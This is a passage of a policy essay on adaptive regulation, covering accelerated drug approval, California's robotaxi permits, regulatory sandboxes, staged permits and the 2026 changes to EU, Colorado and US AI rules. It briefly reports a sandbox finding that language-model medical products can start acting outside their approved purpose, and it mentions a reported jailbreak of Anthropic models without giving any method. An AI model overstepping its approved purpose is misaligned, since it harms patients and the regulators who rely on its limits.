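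Some of the drugs turned out not to lengthen patients' lives or improve their quality of life. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, all more than five years old. Confirmatory trials had shown at least one of these benefits for 20 of them and neither for 19, and the other 7 had no results yet. FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so it had accepted weaker evidence for at least nine. But patients got the 20 useful treatments years earlier than they otherwise would have. The early approvals were a reasonable gamble, but the slow trials left patients taking ineffective drugs for much longer than necessary.

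Withdrawal could also take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020, but its maker objected, and it stayed on the market until April 2023.

Congress strengthened FDA's powers in December 2022, in the same law that authorised change control plans. FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approving a drug. It must set conditions for the trial, which can include a target completion date, and companies must report on its progress about every six months. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

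FDA has used both new powers. In March 2024 it declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug, because the confirmatory trials had not enrolled enough patients. A month earlier it had withdrawn approval of Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, seven months after its staff proposed doing so. The same process took two and a half years for Makena, but Pepaxto was an easier case because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States.

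### California's driverless-car permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Companies that carry passengers also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. By August 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise had every permit it needed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Within days, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

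The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service happened on 2 October. After hitting a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, the car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. DMV officials met Cruise the next day. According to the DMV, the video they saw ended at the first stop, and they learned about the dragging later from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

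Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm it hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Either way, the DMV lacked the most important fact for eleven days, while other cars with the same software kept driving. In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. The DMV had ample power to act, but it relied on Cruise to describe the company's own failure.

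The California DMV adopted revised rules on 28 April 2026, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. They keep the three stages and open them to heavy vehicles, which the state had excluded. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy ones 500,000 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The rules also tighten permit, safety-case, reporting and enforcement requirements for all manufacturers, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). The Public Utilities Commission's separate rules for robotaxis haven't changed. Some of the DMV's provisions took effect immediately and others later, according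 to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

Meeting the mileage requirements proves little about crash rates. By the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure, 50,000 miles without a crash is consistent with as many as 60 crashes per million miles. Human drivers had about 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles in the insurance institute's study of Waymo. Even 500,000 miles without a crash would be consistent with as many as 6. The test miles may reveal obvious faults, but the decision to move to the next stage has to depend mostly on other parts of the safety case. Evidence about serious crashes can come only from large fleets, so the DMV will still be learning whether a system is safe after it has granted the last permit.

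### Sandboxes and temporary waivers

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules adjusted. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or join another country's. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027.

In an EU sandbox, the company and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system. The authority gives guidance, can stop the testing if a serious risk can't be controlled, and writes a final report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't face fines under the Act, but the Act's main duties still apply, and the company must compensate anyone its system injures.

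The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, would go further. AI companies could ask for federal rules to be waived or modified for two years, and could renew the waiver four times, for ten years in total. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they planned to reduce them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme and could overrule an agency that refused a waiver. If an agency missed its deadline for replying, the office would assume that it had no objection, even if the agency had too few staff to study the application in time. Because waivers could last ten years, companies would also have little reason to produce evidence quickly.

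Utah already grants temporary waivers under a 2024 law. In January 2026 it announced an agreement that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for common medicines without a doctor's approval. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI can issue them without review. This is a sensible, narrow start, but even 250 renewals without a mistake would be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2 per cent, so the state will need to keep checking a sample after this initial review ends.

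### What regulators have learned from sandboxes

Sandboxes seem to help the companies that get into them. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms in the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering. The sandbox may have reduced investors' uncertainty about regulation, but the finding doesn't show that the regulator learned anything.

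Britain's AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI, provides better evidence on that point. It took 4 of 36 applicants in its pilot and 7 of 51 in its second phase, as the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) records. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes several lessons:

- Users may check a device's output less carefully as they get used to it, so a regulator shouldn't treat human oversight as a fixed safeguard.
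- Products based on language models can start doing things outside their approved purpose if they lack active guardrails.
- A change in performance can be statistically significant without mattering to patients, so pass marks should reflect clinical importance.

The first lesson was already familiar from research on automation bias. The second is more useful because it concerns how products change beyond what a regulator approved. The MHRA also learned that makers can't tell which changes need a new assessment, and recommended guidance on change control plans.

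An independent evaluation of the sandbox found that participants were very satisfied. Their most consistent request was for clearer guidance based on MHRA's insights, which suggests that MHRA had learned more than it had put into rules. The evaluation couldn't show that the sandbox had made patients safer, and seven volunteers chosen from 51 applicants are unlikely to represent the industry. Much of the learning came from workshops and case studies, which any regulator could run without waiving a rule. A waiver is easier to justify when the rule prevents the test, as a ban on driverless cars would.

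A government could get more from a sandbox by deciding beforehand which rule the trial might change and what result would change it. Utah could announce, for example, that it will permanently allow AI to renew prescriptions for a class of medicines if independent doctors find fewer than a certain number of serious errors in 5,000 renewals. Without a decision like this, the trial may satisfy the company but produce a report that nobody uses.

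### Designing a staged permit

The first stage has to be small enough to limit the harm but large enough to show whether the chatbot meets the standard. If 2 per cent of the chatbot's 5,000 conversations at the ten clinics are emergencies, the stage will include about 100 of them. Five misses would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, so the regulator still wouldn't know whether the chatbot met the standard. If the chatbot really misses 3 per cent of emergencies, the regulator would probably need about 30,000 conversations to show that the rate is below 5 per cent. The regulator can accept a stage that large because a nurse reads every conversation in it.

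The permit should also state when the evidence is due and what happens if it is late. An accelerated approval normally continues while the trial runs late, but the chatbot's permit could go back to covering only the clinics on that date unless the maker has delivered its study. This is a sunset clause for one system, and it suits a permit because the maker knows the deadline and has a strong reason to meet it. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes something similar, a certificate for each use of an AI system, with conditions and an expiry date, that the authority can suspend after a serious incident. The proposal is untested, and it relies on scoring qualities such as "alignment" from 0 to 100, which nobody can yet do reliably.

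According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, software tools used to certify aircraft lose their approval by default when their operating environment changes, unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. A regulator could apply the same rule when a hospital offers the chatbot to a new group of patients before the permission expires.

The rules also have to settle who pays when proof is late. With accelerated approval, patients and insurers bore most of the cost of late trials. Suppose the chatbot earns its maker $40 million a year, and the maker thinks there is an even chance that the study will end its permit. Each year of delay is then worth $20 million to the maker on average, so a $1 million fine would do little to deter it, but a charge of $25 million for each late year would make delay unprofitable. The regulator could collect that money in advance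 and return it when the study arrives.

Such a charge could ruin a small company whose study is late for a good reason, such as a shortage of patients. The regulator could allow extensions for causes outside the company's control, but every company would then claim one. A reasonable compromise would be to allow extensions but pause expansion while they last, which gives the company more time without exposing more people.

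The power to withdraw permission works best in small steps. A regulator that can only cancel a permit may hesitate to act on a moderate problem, whereas the DMV could ask for a smaller fleet within days of the fire-engine crash. For software, a smaller step might be a return to the previous version. The regulator also needs a source of information other than the permit holder, such as hospital records for the chatbot or police reports for cars, because otherwise it may not know when it should act.

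### When withdrawal stops working

In 1996 FDA granted accelerated approval to midodrine, a drug for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up. By 2010 no trial had confirmed the benefit, and FDA proposed withdrawing the drug. About 100,000 Americans had received prescriptions for it in 2009. Patients and doctors protested, and FDA let it stay on the market. The patients may well have been right that it helped them, but FDA could no longer enforce the condition on which it had approved the drug.

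AI systems can create the same dependence. Participants in the MHRA's workshop noted that it may be unrealistic for hospitals to stop using a tool once they have changed their staffing and routines around it. Suppose the chatbot now handles 2 million conversations a year that nurses used to handle in ten minutes each. Replacing it would take about 333,000 hours of nursing a year, or about 200 full-time nurses. If the health service has already let those nurses go, switching off a chatbot that misses 8 per cent of emergencies could leave patients with no advice at all, which might be worse.

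This is the entrenchment Collingridge described, and it can happen even in a system designed to avoid it. The regulator can slow it down by requiring the health service to keep a working alternative, and by widening the permit only to a scale that the alternative could handle. Keeping spare nurses costs money, and the health service will be tempted to stop paying for them after a few good years. The regulator should therefore get its best evidence before the national stage, while it can still refuse permission.

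A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that it offers only to vetted testers, or to the public through its own website, but once it publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Approving publication is a one-time decision even at the end of a staged process, so the developer should have to meet the standard of evidence for a step that can't be reversed.

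## Stability against adaptation

A regulator that can widen, narrow or withdraw permission can correct its mistakes, but somebody has to adjust to every correction. Hospitals rewrite their procedures, developers rebuild their tests, and inspectors learn new rules. Stable rules avoid this work and have other benefits:

- Companies and public bodies can plan, because they know what the law will require when a product is ready.
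- The law treats people equally, since two firms that sell the same chatbot a year apart have the same duties.
- Companies invest in compliance, for example in a monitoring system that takes years to pay for itself.
- Lobbyists have fewer openings, because it is hard to influence a rule that nobody is about to rewrite.

Adaptation lets a legislature correct mistakes, deal with new dangers and drop requirements that no longer help anyone, such as the one to add extra metal to cast parts. It can also undo the results of past lobbying, which a stable rule would preserve.

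Some companies seem to value stability even more than light regulation. The American technology industry had bet heavily on President Trump's hands-off approach to AI, but *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by late June 2026, his administration's plans to vet models had some in the industry longing for regulation like President Biden's.

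### When a change pays for itself

Suppose an outdated rule on medical chatbots costs a country $8 million a year in needless tests and missed emergencies. Changing it would cost a one-time $10 million for new software, procedures and training. The savings would cover that cost after 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 years, so the change is worth making only if the new rule lasts longer than that. A legislature that changed the rule every year would spend $10 million each time to save $8 million.

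In practice, a rule usually goes out of date gradually. Suppose a new rule fits perfectly at first, but the yearly cost of its growing misfit rises by $8 million with each year that passes. If the legislature revises the rule every *T* years, the average cost in millions of dollars a year is

10 ÷ *T* + 4 × *T*

The first part is the cost of making changes, and the second is the cost of keeping a rule that no longer fits. The total is lowest when *T* is the square root of 10 ÷ 4, which is about 1.6 years, or 19 months.

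| Time between revisions | Cost of changes per year | Cost of misfit per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |
| 1 year | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| 19 months | $6.3 million | $6.3 million | $12.6 million |
| 4 years | $2.5 million | $16 million | $18.5 million |

If AI changed four times as fast, the best interval would only halve, to between nine and ten months. Faster technology therefore justifies more frequent revision, but not proportionally more. If each change cost $2.5 million instead of $10 million, the legislature could revise the rule twice as often and halve the total cost.

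The people who pay for a change may not be the ones it helps. If chatbot makers pay the $10 million and patients suffer most of the harm from the old rule, the makers will oppose a change that would benefit the country for a decade. A change to a rule against catastrophe can pay for itself much faster. If a gap in that rule costs $5 billion a year in expected harm, a $10 million change that closes it recovers its cost in less than a day.

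### What learning is worth

These calculations assume that the legislature already knows which rule is better. Finding out also costs money, as American environmental agencies have learned from "adaptive management", in which they monitor the effects of their decisions about rivers, forests and wildlife and adjust those decisions as they learn. Holly Doremus, a law professor at Berkeley, thought people were more enthusiastic about the method than the evidence justified. In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, she argues that agencies should use it only when the benefits of learning outweigh the drawbacks over the relevant period. The drawbacks include the expense of modelling, monitoring and data analysis, as well as harder oversight and repeated political fights that a final decision would have ended.

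Adaptive management makes sense only when an agency knows too little to be confident now but can learn enough to decide better later. Doremus therefore proposes that the agency estimate, before it starts, how much it is likely to learn and how much that would improve its decisions, with outside experts checking the estimate for large or prominent programmes.

Suppose a study of real chatbot conversations would cost $3 million and has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a better rule, worth $5 million a year. If the finding stays valid for four years, the study's expected value is 0.2 × $20 million, or $4 million, which is more than it costs. If makers replace their models so often that the finding stays valid for only one year, the expected value falls to $1 million, which is less than the study costs. The expected value is also too low, at $2 million, if the finding stays valid for four years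 but the regulator has only a 50 per cent chance of acting on it.

For AI, this favours evidence that remains useful when the model changes. Every later chatbot can be compared with a study of how often nurses miss emergencies, whereas a detailed study of one version may be obsolete by the time it is published. A study that fails the test may become worthwhile if someone can make it cheaper. Doremus suggests designating areas for environmental experiments, much like regulatory sandboxes.

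The test's weakness is that the 20 per cent is a guess, and an agency that doesn't want to learn could guess low. Doremus assumes for the sake of her analysis that agencies act in good faith, but says this is often untrue. She also warns that adaptive management can give agencies an excuse to delay politically unpopular limits.

### Adaptive management in American courts

The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues described adaptive management in a 1978 book. In a later eight-step version, an agency defines the problem, sets goals, records the starting conditions, builds models, chooses actions, carries them out, monitors the results and evaluates them, then begins again. Some versions include experiments, such as comparing ways to control an invasive species on small plots.

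*Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman, 2010) found that federal agencies had reduced adaptive management to the slogan "learning while doing". Ruhl and Fischman call this diluted version "a/m-lite" and say it resembles improvised contingency planning more than planned learning. One example is the Klamath River basin in Oregon and California, where farmers, fishers, tribes and wildlife compete for water. A committee of scientists that included Ruhl found that agencies there had made little effort to use adaptive management. They had mostly put off action or responded to crises by trial and error.

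Judges often endorsed adaptive management in theory but were disappointed by what agencies did in its name. Ruhl and Fischman found that large-scale plans were more likely to survive in court than small ones. The method also worked well when an agency based its studies of particular sites on an earlier, broad environmental study. But even the best monitoring and adjustment procedures couldn't replace evidence that a plan would meet legal standards.

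That last finding matters most for AI. If the law requires chatbots to catch 95 per cent of emergencies, a regulator should approve one only if there is good reason to expect it to meet that standard. A promise from its maker to watch for problems and fix them isn't enough. There were few court decisions when Ruhl and Fischman wrote, and those decisions concerned natural resources, so they are only a partial guide to AI.

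The two scholars wanted Congress to provide more money and clearer standards, but expected neither. They thought even a/m-lite could work if agencies committed to definite standards, faced arguments with the public and didn't use adaptive management to dodge burdensome procedures.

### A separate legal track

Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, partly blame the law for agencies' reluctance to adjust their rules. American agencies must usually study a decision in detail, take public comments and then defend the result in court, which gives them a strong reason to leave a finished rule alone. If each round takes a year, an agency that wants to adjust a rule every six months will have to start the second adjustment before it has finished the first.

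Craig and Ruhl therefore drafted a model law that would create a separate procedure for adaptive management. An agency would first have to qualify for it, then write a plan with goals, standards and monitoring. It could make adjustments under the plan, including emergency ones, and would stop at set points to evaluate the results and begin the next round. The law also includes a way to leave the procedure, which they stress would not suit most agency decisions.

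The obstacles they identify, which are public participation, judicial review and the finality of decisions, also protect people from arbitrary changes. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency turned against its own limit on fine particles but couldn't simply cancel it. The agency asked a court to do so, and the court refused. A faster procedure makes bad changes easier as well as good ones. The goals and standards in the plan would therefore have to be specific enough for a court to tell whether an adjustment served them.

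### Three revisions in 2026

The EU, Colorado and the US federal government all changed important AI rules or policies in 2026, for different mixtures of reasons:

| Change | New safety evidence | Missing preparation | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU postponed its high-risk duties | None from the duties, which had not applied | Late standards, guidance and national authorities | Concern about costs and competitiveness |
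| Colorado replaced its AI Act | None from the act, which had not applied | Doubts about whether the duties were workable | Pressure from business, the governor and the White House |
| The US government forced two models off the market | A reported way round a model's safeguards | The government had not finished its testing framework | Possibly a feud with the developer |

### The EU's postponement

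The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties for systems on the high-risk list by 16 months, six days before they were due to start on 2 August. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid for work that their rivals could now put off.

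According to the regulation, the duties were postponed because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would supervise companies were all late. This had made compliance more expensive than expected and threatened to make the duties ineffective. The best defence of the postponement is that companies would otherwise have had to guess what the law required, and authorities in different countries might have given them different answers.

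Raposo complained that the duties themselves are too demanding. Supporters of the duties can object that the delay exempts some systems for much longer than 16 months. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new copies. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

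Suppose two companies sell identical software for sorting job applications, one from November 2027 and the other from January 2028. Only the second has to meet the high-risk duties. The first can stay exempt for years by leaving the design unchanged, which gives it a reason not to improve the software. Delaying the duties longer lets more systems qualify for this exemption.

The regulation says its changes don't reduce the protection the AI Act is meant to provide. That claim is hard to reconcile with the longer list of exempt systems. The regulation also weakens a duty that was already in force. Companies had to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to support staff learning, but needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding. The regulation cites data on the burden of the old duty but doesn't present them, and it gives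 no evidence about whether the duty had prevented any harm.

The ban on nudifying tools, in the same regulation, did respond to harm. According to the regulation's text, the spread of these tools had created an urgent need for a prohibition. A single amendment can therefore combine a change based on evidence of harm with one made because officials weren't ready.

### Colorado's repeal and replacement

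Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI didn't discriminate in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they postponed its start date from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced the law.

Business groups had complained that the duties were vague and costly. In a December 2025 order, the president also singled out the law as one that might force AI models to produce false results. Consumer and civil rights groups defended it as protection against decisions that people often can't see or challenge.

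Colorado replaced the act before anyone could observe whether it reduced discrimination or what compliance cost, so the state gave up the chance to test either side's predictions. The change lacked the systematic effort to gather new facts that planned adaptation requires. Supporters of the replacement can argue that it is better to correct a law before it does damage, and that legislators can learn from criticism as well as from experience. That is reasonable if the fault is visible in the text, such as a definition that nobody can apply, but the act's effects on discrimination and its compliance costs could only be learned from experience.

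Companies may also have learned from it to delay preparing. Suppose preparing early for a law costs a company $1 million, and preparing in a rush costs $1.5 million. If the company thinks the chance of repeal before the law applies is more than one in three, waiting costs less on average. Each repeal makes the next one seem more likely, and companies that haven't prepared have a stronger reason to lobby for repeal.

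### The American pre-release arrangements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House prepared an executive order in response but abruptly postponed it in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the limit at 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

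The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), doesn't explain the choice of 30 days. It gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access and lets the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests to help decide which models the framework covers. It also states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing.

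Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department cited national security, and the dispute concerned a possible "jailbreak", a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July. An article in Lawfare says this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

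On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The government reportedly allowed a broad release in July.

The government had some new evidence, since Mythos's abilities were real and someone had reported a flaw. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Part of the problem was that the framework wasn't due until the start of August, so on 12 June officials had no settled procedure for judging how serious the report was.

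Others suspect a political motive, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls served as a threat to every other developer. But the left-leaning think tank also accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The public record is consistent with either explanation.

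The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends the voluntary framework, saying it standardises what developers had already begun to do, such as OpenAI's programme for giving trusted security experts early access. An article in Just Security also calls testing before release worthwhile, but objects that a voluntary system can't bind a developer who refuses to take part. Another Just Security article points out that the government would legally need a statute to make the process mandatory, and the order invokes none.

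These arguments suggest that Congress should decide when the government may hold back a model. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Officials could still act within hours, but a developer would know what officials had to show to justify a restriction and how to challenge it.

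Sudden restrictions can also weaken the government's control over AI, because customers who have just lost access to one model have a good reason to prefer another that no government can switch off. The day after the order to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, and promoted it as free of borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, though the order may explain how the company promoted it.

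### Fixed aims with adjustable details

A common proposal for combining stability and adaptation is to fix a law's aims and let officials adjust the details. EU law already works roughly this way, because the Commission may use delegated acts to change only "non-essential elements" of a law. For example, the 2026 regulation requires the Commission to specify where another EU product-safety law that protects people equally well can apply instead of an AI Act duty. The Commission chooses the products and duties, but it may not reduce the overall level of protection. The Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three months.

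This helps companies plan, but only to a degree, because the cost of complying with a rule depends mostly on its details. If the regulator raised the chatbot's pass mark from 95 to 99 per cent, the aim of protecting patients would stay the same, but the maker might need a new product. Advance notice and limits on the size of each adjustment would therefore still matter.

The EU's final AI Act kept the aims of the European Commission's 2021 draft, which were to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. But the draft's way of classifying AI systems was hard to apply to general-purpose models. It sorted systems mainly by their intended use, so software for marking exams was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A large language model can do both jobs, and its developer may not know which one a customer will choose.

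The EU avoided having to amend the Act as law only because it was still a draft when these models spread. If the 2021 draft had already been in force, the Commission could have added uses to the high-risk list. But that would not have created the duties needed for model developers, which had to apply whatever customers did with the models, or provided anyone to enforce them. The Parliament and the Council would have had to amend the Act, which might have taken less than a year, as the Omnibus did, or three years, as the Act itself did.

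Fixing the aims and leaving the details adjustable therefore failed this test. The aims still applied, and officials could have adjusted the details, but the categories that connected them no longer fitted the technology. This approach works better for changes that legislators can foresee. For example, the chapter on general-purpose models presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can change that number by delegated act. That power should help with larger or more efficient versions of today's models, but may not help with a new kind of AI.

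The 2026 regulation leaves some room for unforeseen types of AI. It lists the types that an organisation can apply to assess, and one entry covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An organisation could therefore seek approval to assess a new kind of system before the EU had a category for it. However, the entry doesn't explain how to assess an AI agent well.

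Some reviews need to cover a law's structure as well as its numbers, because nobody can foresee which category will fail. The first review of the whole AI Act is due by August 2029, eight years after the original draft, whose categories did not fit the general-purpose models that followed. An earlier review of the categories alone would cost less and could catch the next mismatch sooner.

### Scheduled dates, notice and reasons

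Scheduled revision dates make changes cheaper by grouping them. Suppose $6 million of the $10 million cost of changing the chatbot rule goes on software and training that any revision would require. Three separate changes cost $30 million, but three made together cost $18 million because the $6 million is spent only once. Companies also know when to expect changes. But an urgent correction may have to wait, so the law needs an exception for emergencies, much as American air-quality law allows revisions between its five-yearly reviews. Legislators also have to keep to the schedule, or companies will stop relying on it.

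A notice period involves a similar trade-off. Suppose six months' notice would halve the cost of a change, saving $5 million, but the old rule would do another $4 million of harm in that time. The notice would be just worth giving. If the old rule would do $10 million of harm in those six months, the notice would not be worth giving. Notice should therefore be shorter when the old rule is more harmful.

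The EU's ban on nudifying tools doesn't apply until 2 December 2026, four months after the amendment took effect, although the regulation described it as urgent. The delay gives makers of general image software time to add safeguards, but it is harder to justify for tools made only to produce these images. By contrast, Anthropic got no useful notice in June of a ban that the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". If a model is dangerous, even a month's notice may be too long, but officials can still give a brief reason at once and a full one later.

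Publishing the reasons for a rule change takes little effort and lets outsiders judge whether evidence, poor preparation or politics caused it. Anyone can read the EU's explanation of its postponement and look for gaps. By contrast, when the American framework was ready in August, the government planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some of its terms reached the public through the press. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that during the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

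In September the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether developers could share models with foreign governments. Companies outside the process can't comply with rules they have never seen, or tell when those rules change.

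A columnist at Semafor notes that governments don't approve medicines by secret methods, but suspects that officials have few settled methods to hide yet. If so, publishing the framework would give away little. The government has good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. That doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal.

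Published reasons can still be pretexts. Reasons are most useful when they cite evidence and state what would change the decision. The chatbot regulator might write that it made the test harder because the chatbot missed 24 of 200 real emergencies, and that it will reconsider if needless hospital visits rise by more than 10%. Reviewers could check both figures, and companies would know what might lead the regulator to change the test again.
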